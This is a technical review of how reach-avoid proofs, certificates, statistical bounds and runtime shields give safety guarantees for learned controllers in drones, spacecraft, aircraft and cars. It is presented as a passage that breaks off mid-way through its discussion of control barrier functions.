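# Broader impacts of provably safe reinforcement learning controllers in aircraft, robots and vehicles

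## What a reach-avoid guarantee says about a learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards later. Engineers use this method to produce controllers for drones, legged robots and vehicles. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that takes measurements of a machine's situation and returns its next command. This training favours good behaviour on average but does not rule out bad behaviour. Some researchers therefore add a reach-avoid guarantee, a mathematical statement that the machine will reach its goal without first entering a dangerous state, either always or with at least a stated probability.

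Learned controllers without any such guarantee already fly close to the limits of their hardware. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology. Its control network has only three layers of 64 neurons, was trained in simulation, and sends motor commands 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi, and it reached speeds of up to 100 km/h on the track. The evidence for its reliability is a flight record, in which the team's most dependable network succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights. Most of the mishaps came from development or hardware problems. A success rate that is good enough for racing would be too low for carrying parcels over a street.

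### A drone, a pad and a building

Take a delivery drone that has to land on a pad behind an office building. Its state $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describes it at time step $t$: position, speed, tilt, perhaps battery charge. Its action $a_t$ is the command to its motors. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, w_t),$$

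where $w_t$ is a random disturbance such as a gust of wind. The policy $\pi$ is another name for the learned controller, so that $a_t = \pi(x_t)$. Policy and dynamics running together form the closed loop, in which each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. One slightly wrong command may be harmless or fatal depending on where the loop carries the drone afterwards. A useful guarantee therefore has to concern the loop, and not the network's answer to a single input.

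During training, the drone, usually a simulated one, collects a reward at every step, and the algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected total. People design this reward by hand. For a small drone that had to avoid obstacles, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a weight of 20 to settling at the reference point and small negative weights to high speed and abrupt changes of command. A separate safety term covers the requirement that the drone stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena.

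A well-designed reward does not guarantee safety. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can overlook a detail, so a policy can score well and still behave unsafely, and that even a correct reward gives no assurance in states unlike those met in training. Adding rewards together creates another problem, because a quick delivery can offset a scrape against a wall. A requirement such as "never touch the building" must hold at every moment of the flight, so good flying elsewhere cannot make up for a breach.

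### Reaching, avoiding, and why both

The target set $T$ contains every state that counts as having landed on the pad. The unsafe set $U$ contains every state in which the drone touches the building. Following the definition that Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use, a policy meets the reach-avoid requirement at level $p$ if, for every permitted starting state $x_0$,

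$$\mathbb{P}_{x_0}\big[\,\text{there is a time } t \text{ with } x_t \in T \text{ and } x_{t'} \notin U \text{ for all } t' \le t\,\big] \;\ge\; p.$$

From any permitted start, the probability that the drone eventually reaches the pad without touching the building first is at least $p$.

Whoever writes such a requirement must choose how much time to allow and what to include in $U$. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) lets the time be a fixed number of steps or unlimited; a limited battery would suggest a fixed number. On the second choice, Krasowski and colleagues note that practitioners often weaken safety to "legal" or "passive" safety, under which a collision that others make inevitable does not count against the machine.

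The remaining probability, $1-p$, covers both crashes and flights that never arrive but don't crash, so a 0.99 guarantee is consistent with anything from no crashes to one crash in a hundred flights. Because $p$ applies to each flight, an operator with 1,000 deliveries a day could see ten failures a day on average without contradicting that guarantee. The formula also doesn't cover anything after arrival. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Global to Local* that an optimal reach-avoid policy may leave the target again, and they switch their simulated racing drone to a different controller once it gets there.

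Control engineers call the avoid part of the guarantee safety and the reach part liveness. Safety alone is not enough, since a drone that never takes off is safe but useless. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) make this point about robots in general in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, and add that proving the two parts separately is not enough either. Suppose the drone has enough charge to fly straight to the pad but not to go around the building. It could reach the pad if the building weren't there, and it can stay safe by landing where it is, but it cannot do both in one flight. The reach-avoid set is the set of states from which a single sequence of commands achieves both.

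Including the goal also helps the mathematics. A drone that hovers forever in gusty wind, with a small chance of an accident at every moment, may well crash eventually with probability 1. If that probability is 1 from nearly every state, it doesn't help distinguish good states from bad ones. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. When they trained a network on falls alone, with no target, it labelled every state unsafe, including the 23.6% of test cases in which the robot was safe.

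### Four things called a guarantee

Researchers use "guarantee" for results of very different strength. Krasowski and colleagues use "provably safe" more narrowly than a newcomer would expect, only for methods that enforce safety during both training and operation. This excludes work that only verifies a finished policy.

The strictest kind of result is a proof over all states of a model, a mathematical or simulated description of the machine and its surroundings. Žikelić and colleagues train a policy together with a certificate, a function over the states whose checked properties imply the reach-avoid inequality. On three small tasks they verified probabilities of 93.3% (a two-dimensional system), 92.1% (balancing a pendulum) and 90.4% (steering past two obstacles). If the verification tool is sound, meaning that it never verifies a false claim, such a proof covers every permitted starting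 state, including those that no tester would have thought of. The proof applies to a real machine only if that machine behaves as the model does.

One also can't count on training a policy in the ordinary way and proving it safe later. Žikelić and colleagues briefly trained three policies with standard methods and tried to verify them unchanged, but failed on all three. When they let the policy change along with the certificate, they obtained guarantees of 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but verification still failed on the pendulum.

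A learned value estimate is a network's prediction, expressed as a score, of the prospects of safe arrival from a given state. In Hsu and colleagues' method, the sign of the score indicates whether safe arrival is possible, while Fontanari and colleagues train their network to output a probability. Hsu and colleagues prove that their learning rule converges to a cautious approximation of the reach-avoid set under suitable conditions, but they do not extend that result to the deep networks needed for complicated machines. They treat such a network as an "untrusted oracle" and supervise it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) likewise argues that a learned certificate needs formal verification before anyone can rely on the region it marks as safe.

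A value estimate alone guarantees nothing, but it can be useful. Fontanari and colleagues used theirs to switch a hopping robot to a backup policy whenever the estimated chance of success fell below 99%. At the noise level used in training, the robot succeeded in 97.2% of runs on average, compared with 90.8% without the switch. They attribute the shortfall from 99% to a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the robot encountered in the test.

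Another approach is a safety filter that monitors the controller at runtime and has a backup. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that measures the risk, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback applies. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), the proof concerns only a small region around an equilibrium, such as a steady hover, where a simple controller can hold the drone indefinitely. During flight, the software uses the equations of motion to compute whether the backup could still bring the drone safely to that region, and it alters any command that would make this impossible, so the learned policy itself needs no proof. The method kept every run safe in simulated tasks, including one with a quadrotor described by ten state variables.

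The theorem guarantees that the system avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches its goal. A drone whose monitor keeps intervening may hover safely without ever delivering its parcel. The theorem also assumes known dynamics with no randomness. On a real machine, the filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the computation fails (*Physical AI*, 2026).

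The remaining kind is a statistical bound from sampled runs. Engineers run the closed loop many times and calculate how bad the true failure rate could be, given what they saw. Smith and colleagues use a standard result that fixes the number of runs in advance:

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated probability that a new run violates the calculated bound, $1-\beta$ is the confidence in that statement, and $d$ is the number of quantities fitted to the runs. With $d = 1$, a tolerated probability of 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the formula gives 1,582 runs. Raising the confidence adds few runs because the number depends on the logarithm of $\beta$, but lowering the tolerated probability to 0.01% raises the number to about 158,000.

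A bound like this holds for runs drawn in the same way as the sample. It describes only how often runs succeed, so there could still be a starting state from which the drone always crashes, and it no longer applies if January's winds differ from those sampled in June. No sample can establish certainty, which is partly why Fontanari and colleagues, who ran 4,000 trials from each state they tested, set their standard at 99%. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, nevertheless regard statistical guarantees as the right aim for systems with learned parts, because they judge that existing work does not achieve provable guarantees. That judgement seems too sweeping for small control problems like those of Žikelić and colleagues, but it is easier to defend for the large perception networks and open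 city streets that Bensalem and colleagues mostly have in mind.

Researchers also combine these approaches. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), for instance, statistically bounds a learned value estimate and then uses the estimate to decide when a backup should take over. Readers who see a controller described as "guaranteed safe" therefore need to check which part of the system the guarantee covers.

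### From the model to the machine

However strong the mathematics, most of these results concern a description of the drone. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on such systems, give the distinction a precise form. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a true-or-false property of a model and the material that went into the design, such as training data. An operational guarantee $G$ is a falsifiable statement about the real machine in the environment where it runs. An assumption $A$ is a condition on the pairing of the two, one that could hold and could also fail. They are related by

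$$\hat{G} \wedge A \;\Rightarrow\; G.$$

If the property holds for the model, and the assumptions hold for this machine in this place, then the property holds for the machine.

Suppose the proof for the delivery drone assumed gusts of no more than 8 metres per second, and a gust reaches 12. The theorem is still true, but it no longer gives a reason to believe the operational claim. The drone may hit the building or get through unharmed.

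A proof over a model's states, the theorem behind a runtime monitor, and a bound from simulated runs are all abstract guarantees. A bound from real flights concerns the real drone, but extending it to next month's flights requires assuming that conditions stay the same. Li and colleagues call this assumption "no distribution shift" and use it as an example. An unchecked value estimate is not even an abstract guarantee, because nobody has shown that it is right about the model.

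One way to make the step to the real machine safer is to use a conservative model. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover all safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including uncertainties. However, this rules out some manoeuvres that the controller could have flown. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tried to reduce this restriction with a real drone flying through a canyon under disturbances unknown in advance. Their software estimated the disturbances from data gathered in flight and adjusted its safety analysis of the learned controller to match.

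### Where opinions divide

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about how far to rely on the guarantees in aircraft, robots and road vehicles. Some think engineers should prove a controller safe before anyone deploys it, because only a proof covers the states that nobody tested. Others would leave the network unproved and use a monitor and a trusted backup to keep it safe while it runs. Others would judge controllers by tests and their operating record, regardless of any theorems about them. Critics argue that guarantees create risks of their own, since people may use a machine labeled "provably safe" in ways that its assumptions never covered.

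These views differ on whether a proof about a model holds for the real machine, and on how far anyone can trust simulation, where much of the training and testing takes place. They also differ on whether operators and companies stop paying attention once someone has declared the automation safe. Finally, they differ on what evidence a regulator should demand before legally approving a system for use, and on how much weight a court should give a proof after an accident.

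## The case for proving a controller safe before it is deployed

People who want a proof before deployment argue from the limits of testing. A drone has infinitely many possible states, and each test flight follows only one path through them. A proof can cover every state in a model at once. In the strongest version of this view, the lack of such proofs keeps learned controllers out of aircraft and other settings where a rare failure can kill.

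*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to AI systems in general. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and specialists in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. They accept that testing can put a limit on a failure rate. If a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles, though at 95% confidence the limit is about three per million. But the conditions may change. For instance, human drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them.

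Dalrymple and colleagues take civil engineering as their model for progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. They credit a deeper theory of structures with later bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, though better materials and inspection presumably helped too. Nobody today would accept a bridge just because many lorries had crossed it, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI to carry a similar burden of proof.

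*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what sampling might miss. Kresse and colleagues ran a learned controller for a simulated car 1,000 times without a single unsafe run. A verification tool then computed an outer limit on where the car could go and found a possible violation after three time steps. They changed the controller's command in 39 small regions of the state space, several of which the sampled runs had almost never visited, and the new version passed verification. The repair took 42 seconds. The danger may not have been real, because the tool overestimates where the car can go, as Kresse and colleagues acknowledge. But the 1,000 safe runs don't rule it out, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

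Test results for one network are also a poor guide to how the next will behave. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, trained seven networks of different sizes to dock a simulated spacecraft without breaking a speed limit, and ran each one 4,000 times. Six of them docked in at least 99% of runs, but compliance with the speed limit varied widely. Networks with two layers of 8, 16 and 32 neurons stayed within the limit in 11%, 30% and 5% of runs, respectively. The network with two layers of 64 did so in 100% of runs, and the one with two layers of 200 in 92%.

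A proof needs more preparation than a test. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list three inputs to a verification tool: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The tool returns yes or no, and a "no" usually includes a counterexample, which is a run where the property fails. Chip designers use such tools routinely. Dalrymple and colleagues propose much the same arrangement for AI, but accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm when nobody can prove harm impossible.

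### A score that must rise a hundredfold before harm

The obvious way to prove something about a whole flight, analysing a chain with one copy of the network for every time step, quickly becomes unmanageable. Each of the seven spacecraft networks needed at least 50 steps on average to dock, and Mandal and colleagues judged that even the best tools were unlikely to handle a chain that long.

The certificate that Žikelić and colleagues train alongside their controller avoids the chain, because checking it requires looking only one step ahead. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, like the money of a gambler in a casino where no bet favours the player. Here the quantity is a score $V(x)$ for each state $x$, which has to be high wherever the drone would be touching the building. With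 $T$ as the target set, $U$ as the unsafe set and $p$ as the probability to be proved, the score must satisfy four conditions:

1. $V(x) \ge 0$ in every state.
2. $V(x) \le 1$ in every permitted starting state.
3. $V(x) \ge \dfrac{1}{1-p}$ in every state in $U$.
4. For some fixed $\epsilon > 0$, in every state outside $T$ where $V(x) \le \dfrac{1}{1-p}$, the expected score after one step is at most $V(x) - \epsilon$:

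$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big] \;\le\; V(x) - \epsilon.$$

Suppose we want $p = 0.99$ for the delivery drone. Then $1/(1-p)$ is 100, so the drone starts with a score of at most 1 and cannot touch the building without its score reaching at least 100. The score may rise on any particular step. Suppose the drone is in a state that scores 0.8, and a gust has a one-in-ten chance of pushing it to a state that scores 2. Otherwise it moves to a state that scores 0.6. The expected score is then 0.74, a fall of 0.06, which is allowed if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.06. Control engineers have long used Lyapunov functions, which resemble an energy that drains away at every step. In a system with random gusts, there may be no useful function that falls at every step, so Žikelić and colleagues require only that it fall on average.

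The 99% follows from a short argument. Follow the score until the drone lands or the score reaches 100, and freeze it there. Let $q$ be the probability that it reaches 100. The score is never negative, so its final average is at least $100q$. It also never rises on average, so its final average is at most its starting value, which is at most 1. Therefore $100q \le 1$, and $q$ is at most 1%. In general, with $Z_t$ as the frozen score at time $t$,

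$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\sup_t Z_t \ge \tfrac{1}{1-p}\Big] \;\le\; (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[Z_0] \;\le\; 1-p.$$

Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar, cannot borrow, and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a hundred dollars.

The drone could avoid the building and still hover forever. The fixed fall $\epsilon$ rules this out, because a score that starts at 1 or less and cannot drop below zero cannot keep losing $\epsilon$ per step indefinitely. The expected number of steps before the drone lands or the score reaches 100 is at most $1/\epsilon$, or 1,000 steps if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. One of the two must happen eventually, and the score reaches 100 at most 1% of the time, so the drone lands without touching the building at least 99% of the time.

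The figure of 0.99 is only an illustration. The highest probability that Žikelić and colleagues verified on any task was 96.7%, which corresponds to a thirtyfold rise. The method cannot prove $p = 1$ when there are unsafe states to avoid, because the required rise, $1/(1-p)$, would be infinite. In their experiments, certifying safety and arrival together gave stronger guarantees than certifying arrival alone and then deriving what that certificate implied about safety. The arrival-only certificate gave 83.4% instead of 93.3% on the two-dimensional system and 47.9% instead of 92.1% on the pendulum, and it failed on the obstacle task.

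### Training and checking in a loop

Žikelić and colleagues use two programs that take turns to produce such a function for a neural controller, since nobody writes one by hand. The learner trains the controller and the certificate, each a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. It begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a list of sample states. The verifier checks whether the conditions hold in every state. If it finds a state where a check fails, it adds that state to the learner's list, and training resumes.

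The difficult part is checking infinitely many states with finitely many calculations. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and relies on limits to how fast each function can change, known as Lipschitz constants. If a condition holds at a grid point with enough to spare, it must also hold nearby. For the expected fall, the verifier checks at each relevant grid point $\tilde{x}$ that

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[V(f(\tilde{x},\pi(\tilde{x}),w))\big] \;<\; V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\,\big(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\big),$$

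where $\tau$ is the grid spacing and $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller. A function that changes quickly needs a finer grid. This is one reason why high probabilities are expensive: each extra nine in $p$ makes the score climb ten times as far between the start and the building.

The loop either produces a verified controller or returns "unknown" when it reaches a time limit, which was three hours in the experiments. A controller with an unknown result may still be safe, because the grid may have been too coarse or the learner may not have found a suitable certificate.

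This division of labour is probably the best argument for proof as an engineering method. Training can go wrong in any number of ways without invalidating the result, because nothing depends on the learner being right. Only the verifier has to be sound, and it can be the same program for every controller. (Soundness is not automatic, and researchers have found errors in some networks that had passed verification.)

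### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues used a similar loop on a problem from aerospace research. A 12 kg spacecraft has to dock with another one, using thrusters that push with up to 1 newton along each of two axes. Its state consists of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. The speed limit becomes stricter as it approaches. At a distance of $d$ metres, its speed $v$ in metres per second must satisfy

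$$v \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054\,d,$$

which allows about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of ten metres and 0.20 at the dock.

Mandal and colleagues model a machine without random disturbances, so they can guarantee that it always reaches its goal safely, instead of giving a probability. Their certificate assigns each state a score. It combines a Lyapunov function, whose steady fall proves that the machine reaches its goal, with a barrier function, which has a threshold that the machine never crosses. The score must be at most $\beta$ in every starting state and at least $\alpha$ in every unsafe state, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. From any state outside the goal that scores $\beta$ or less, the score must fall by at least $\epsilon$ at each step. A score that starts at or below $\beta$ and only falls can never reach $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ need only be slightly larger than $\beta$. Mandal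 and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and $\alpha$ to 1.00001, whereas a 99% guarantee under random gusts requires $\alpha$ to be 100 times $\beta$.

The proof uses an $\epsilon$ of one ten-millionth. This is enough to show that the spacecraft arrives, but a fall of one unit could take ten million steps, so the proof gives no useful limit on docking time. An operator with limited fuel would want a stronger guarantee.

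The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30. These were roughly the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. Even so, the basic method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours, and that attempt used the smallest range of starting positions. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's value by hand in the goal and the unsafe region, so the network had to learn only the values in between. This allowed the loop to work for starting positions up to three metres from the target along each axis, though only two of five attempts succeeded at that distance.

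Mandal and colleagues extended the range by chaining controllers together. An inner controller, already verified, handles the last few metres. An outer controller only has to bring the spacecraft safely into the region where the inner one's proof applies, and more controllers can be added in the same way. A chain of five covered starts up to 11 metres away along each axis, and the fastest complete run took about 5.7 hours. They proved that, in the model, the spacecraft always docks from these starts without breaking the speed limit. They report that earlier methods could not verify these properties.

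### How far the method scales

A system with four state variables that moves within a few dozen metres is far simpler than an airliner. One response is to choose controllers that are easier to check. Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into cells and give a single command for each cell, so the controller can run as a logic circuit. When verification fails, their software finds the latest moment at which a different command would have kept the machine safe, and changes only the cells involved. They used this method to verify five cruise-control systems for unlimited time and three docking controllers until the moment of docking. For the docking controller that had behaved worst in tests, they changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. But they describe their test systems as relatively low-dimensional and call scaling to more variables the most important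 challenge ahead.

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, try to avoid verifying neural networks altogether. They show that the certificate of Žikelić and colleagues is a special case of a broader family, and search that family for polynomials, for which efficient optimisation methods exist. The controller must also be a polynomial, so this method gives up the neural network that made learned control attractive. It also needs much more computation as variables are added. A polynomial of degree four has up to 15 terms in two variables and 1,001 in ten. The worst-case computation grows with the cube of that number, so it is about 300,000 times greater for ten variables than for two.

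Grids fare worse. With 100 points along each axis, two variables need 10,000 grid points and ten variables need $10^{20}$.

Mandal and colleagues note that verifying a neural network made of the usual piecewise-linear parts is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result concerns only the worst case and does not prove that the running time must grow exponentially, so the practical limits have to be found by experiment.

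Those experiments suggest that the size of the network may not be the main obstacle. The control network that beat the human drone champions has 192 hidden neurons, fewer than the 256 in each controller that Žikelić and colleagues verified. But the racing drone, unlike the systems in their test problems, moves fast in three dimensions, and it has many more state variables and more complicated physics.

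### What proofs would make possible

Proving a learned controller safe is worth the effort only if learned controllers can do things that classical ones can't. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) describe a promising case. They trained a small network to recover a jet trainer automatically when the pilot presses a button after the aircraft stalls, spins or otherwise leaves normal flight, and compared it in simulation with a classical controller. Starting with the aircraft rolled by 100 degrees and climbing at 45 degrees, the network levelled the wings in about six seconds, while the classical controller took eight. The network also brought the climb angle to zero in about eight seconds, which the classical controller never fully managed. In a second case, with less roll and a steeper climb, the network levelled the wings in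 eight seconds instead of twelve.

The network had learned a manoeuvre that the classical controller did not use. It flew the aircraft upside down while correcting the climb, then rolled upright. In the first case, this spared the pilot the negative g-forces that the classical controller had caused.

These results come from simulation, and the experts who preferred the network are employed by Turkish Aerospace, which makes the aircraft. The team also did not prove anything about the network. But the team says that real avionics still use classical methods for this function because of safety requirements, which supports the claim that the lack of guarantees holds back learned control. The task is also a natural reach-avoid problem, since the target is level flight and the team treats a force below −2 g as potentially lethal. During training, the team stopped any run that went below this limit,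 which discourages the network from doing so but does not rule it out. A reach-avoid guarantee would put a proved limit on that risk.

Such a proof would be much harder to obtain than the one for the docking spacecraft. The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues needs equations of motion and a known limit on how fast they change. Demir and colleagues trained against a detailed flight model supplied as a compiled software library, which is enough for simulation but gives a verifier little to analyse. An aircraft's behaviour is also most irregular in stalls and spins. The applications where learned control could help most may therefore be among the hardest to verify.

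Making a controller meet safety requirements can improve its performance rather than reduce it. After Kresse and colleagues repaired their cruise-control systems, the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The original controllers had serious faults, so this gain is weaker evidence about controllers that already work well.

Supporters also expect guarantees to widen the use of machine learning. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe current practice as "train, deploy, and pray". They suggest that fields which have resisted machine learning because of liability or regulation, including autonomous systems, may open up once developers can offer formal guarantees. Their method starts from an existing policy with acceptable risk and uses data from it to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The guarantee is statistical and holds on average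 over many situations, not in each one. They tested the method on medical question answering, on choosing training data and on a synthetic stand-in for designing biological molecules, but not on controlling a vehicle or robot. Their prediction about adoption is reasonable, but it depends on whether regulators, insurers and courts would give such guarantees as much weight as developers hope.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that thorough testing tempts developers to cut corners because it has to be repeated for each new system. They expect that once a good model and specification exist, checking another controller against them should take little effort. The cruise-control experiments fit this expectation. Kresse and colleagues verified and repaired a controller in about two seconds when they supplied the states from which a crash was unavoidable, and in about 19 seconds when the software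 had to work these out. A manufacturer that updates its software every month could save a lot by verifying each update this way instead of repeating road tests.

They also see a benefit for public oversight, because outsiders can read and dispute a written specification, such as the spacecraft's speed limit, in a way they cannot with the weights of a neural network.

### The model and the specification

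Proofs have traditionally required highly specialised labour. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over much of this work, and AI now writes machine-checked proofs about real software. This considerably helps their case, because the labour required was one of the main objections to it. But making proofs easier to produce does not show whether the model resembles the machine or whether the specification captures what people mean by safe, and these are now the harder parts.

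Seshia and colleagues favour verification but acknowledge that it is hard to model a controller's surroundings and to specify correct behaviour. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter. The usual remedy in formal methods is a model that allows the surroundings to do anything they conceivably might. In traffic this would produce so many false alarms that the results would be useless, since a pedestrian could conceivably step out at any moment. It is also hard to define mathematically what it means for a camera system to recognise a human being correctly. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object. This is much easier to write down, although the car still has to detect an object before it can keep its distance.

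Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety, testing included, rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also show how to allow for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The allowance is cautious because it treats every model error as a possible safety failure. The probability of safety it supports also falls quickly as the number of steps grows. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error at each step, a proof of perfect safety over 10,000 steps supports only about a 90% probability of safety in the real world. The racing drone, at 500 commands a second, takes 10,000 steps in 20 seconds.

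So the reply is effective against the view that testing is free of assumptions, but less so against the worry that a guarantee will lead its users to forget the assumptions behind it. The case for proof is therefore strongest for machines with few variables, well-understood physics and controlled surroundings, such as a spacecraft in the last metres before docking, and weakest for a car in a city.

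In their sketch of a safe self-driving system, Dalrymple and colleagues supplement proof with monitors and a backup system. The monitors check during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. When those assumptions fail, the backup follows a smaller set of core safety rules. It must be able to bring the car to a safe state, because a moving car can't just switch its controller off.

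## The case for guarding a learned controller while it runs

If a backup can always bring a car to a safe state, engineers may not need to prove anything about the network that drives it. Instead, a guard can check each of the network's commands before it reaches the brakes and steering, and overrule the dangerous ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) presents this arrangement, called runtime assurance, as a way around the difficulty of verifying neural networks. The guard treats the network as a black box, so verifying the guard gets no harder when the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat the work after retraining. Mandal and colleagues had to keep their docking controller to two layers of 20 neurons so that the proof would finish, whereas a guard for the same spacecraft would not depend on the number of neurons.

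Hobbs and colleagues expect a guard to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not to replace it, and they don't treat a guard as permission to deploy just any network. They advise against a guard where a simple controller would do the job, because it adds cost and more components that can fail.

### The parts of a guard

A car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show why a guard that only checks whether the car has touched the wall acts too late.

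Engineers start with a backup controller, a simple routine that they trust, such as full braking. They then work out the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup would keep the car from ever hitting a wall. While the car drives, a monitor reads its position and speed and predicts where the learned controller's next command would take it. If the car would still be in the safe set, the switching rule lets the command through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over while it can still prevent a crash.

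The car starts in the safe set, and every command that the guard lets through keeps it there, so the backup is available at every step. This safety argument holds regardless of how the network chooses its commands.

Engineers can describe the safe set by a formula in advance for simple machines, but this may be impossible for complicated ones. In that case, the software simulates the backup from the current state and checks that it ends somewhere known to be safe, as in Yun and colleagues' guard for a quadrotor. A car can end at a standstill, a fixed-wing aircraft in a holding circle, and a spacecraft in an orbit that stays clear of others. The simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The software also checks only a finite number of moments along the path, so a strict proof needs an extra margin to cover the gaps.

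Engineers still have to verify the guard itself, but they can verify the monitor, switch and backup separately and then combine the results. Simple switching logic and preplanned manoeuvres also keep the work manageable.

### Braking before an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it by 6 m/s². With $v$ as the speed, $\tau$ as the delay and $b$ as the braking rate, the car needs a distance of

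$$d \;=\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \;=\; 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} \;\approx\; 43 \text{ m}.$$

The vehicle covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and 33 metres while it slows down, so the backup must act about 43 metres before the obstacle. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of deceleration, the braking distance doubles and the total rises to about 77 metres.

If the guard uses the dry-road figure on the wet road, it starts braking at 43 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The switching rule worked as designed, but the guard's model of the road was wrong. A guard depends on a model, as a proof does. The guard's model can be much smaller, though, because it has to describe how the car brakes but not how the network behaves.

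A practical rule must also allow for what the vehicle does before the next check. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give such a rule for a train that has to stop before a certain point on the track. At each check, with at most $T$ seconds between checks, the controller chooses between braking at rate $B$ and accelerating at rate $A$. It may accelerate only if the remaining distance $d$ satisfies

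$$d \;\ge\; vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}.$$

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next check, and the last is the distance needed to stop from the higher speed. For a vehicle at 20 m/s with $T = 0.5$ seconds, $A = 2$ m/s² and $B = 6$ m/s², the right-hand side is about 47 metres. Engineers can use a theorem prover to show that a train obeying this rule never passes the stopping point in the model. A learned controller can then optimise for speed, comfort or low energy use, as long as it satisfies this single inequality.

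### Shields and barrier functions

Researchers in reinforcement learning often call a guard a shield, particularly when it also protects the machine during training. Krasowski and colleagues classify shields by how they deal with unsafe commands. Some replace an unsafe command with a safe one, such as full braking. Others change the unsafe command to the closest one they can verify as safe. A third type removes unsafe commands beforehand, so the network can only choose safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues compared these methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the machine safe, and replacement performed best on average.

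In a car, sudden switches to full braking are unpleasant for passengers and can wear out the brakes. A control barrier function allows a gentler guard. It is a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. In a simple version, the guard limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot{h}(x) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x),$$

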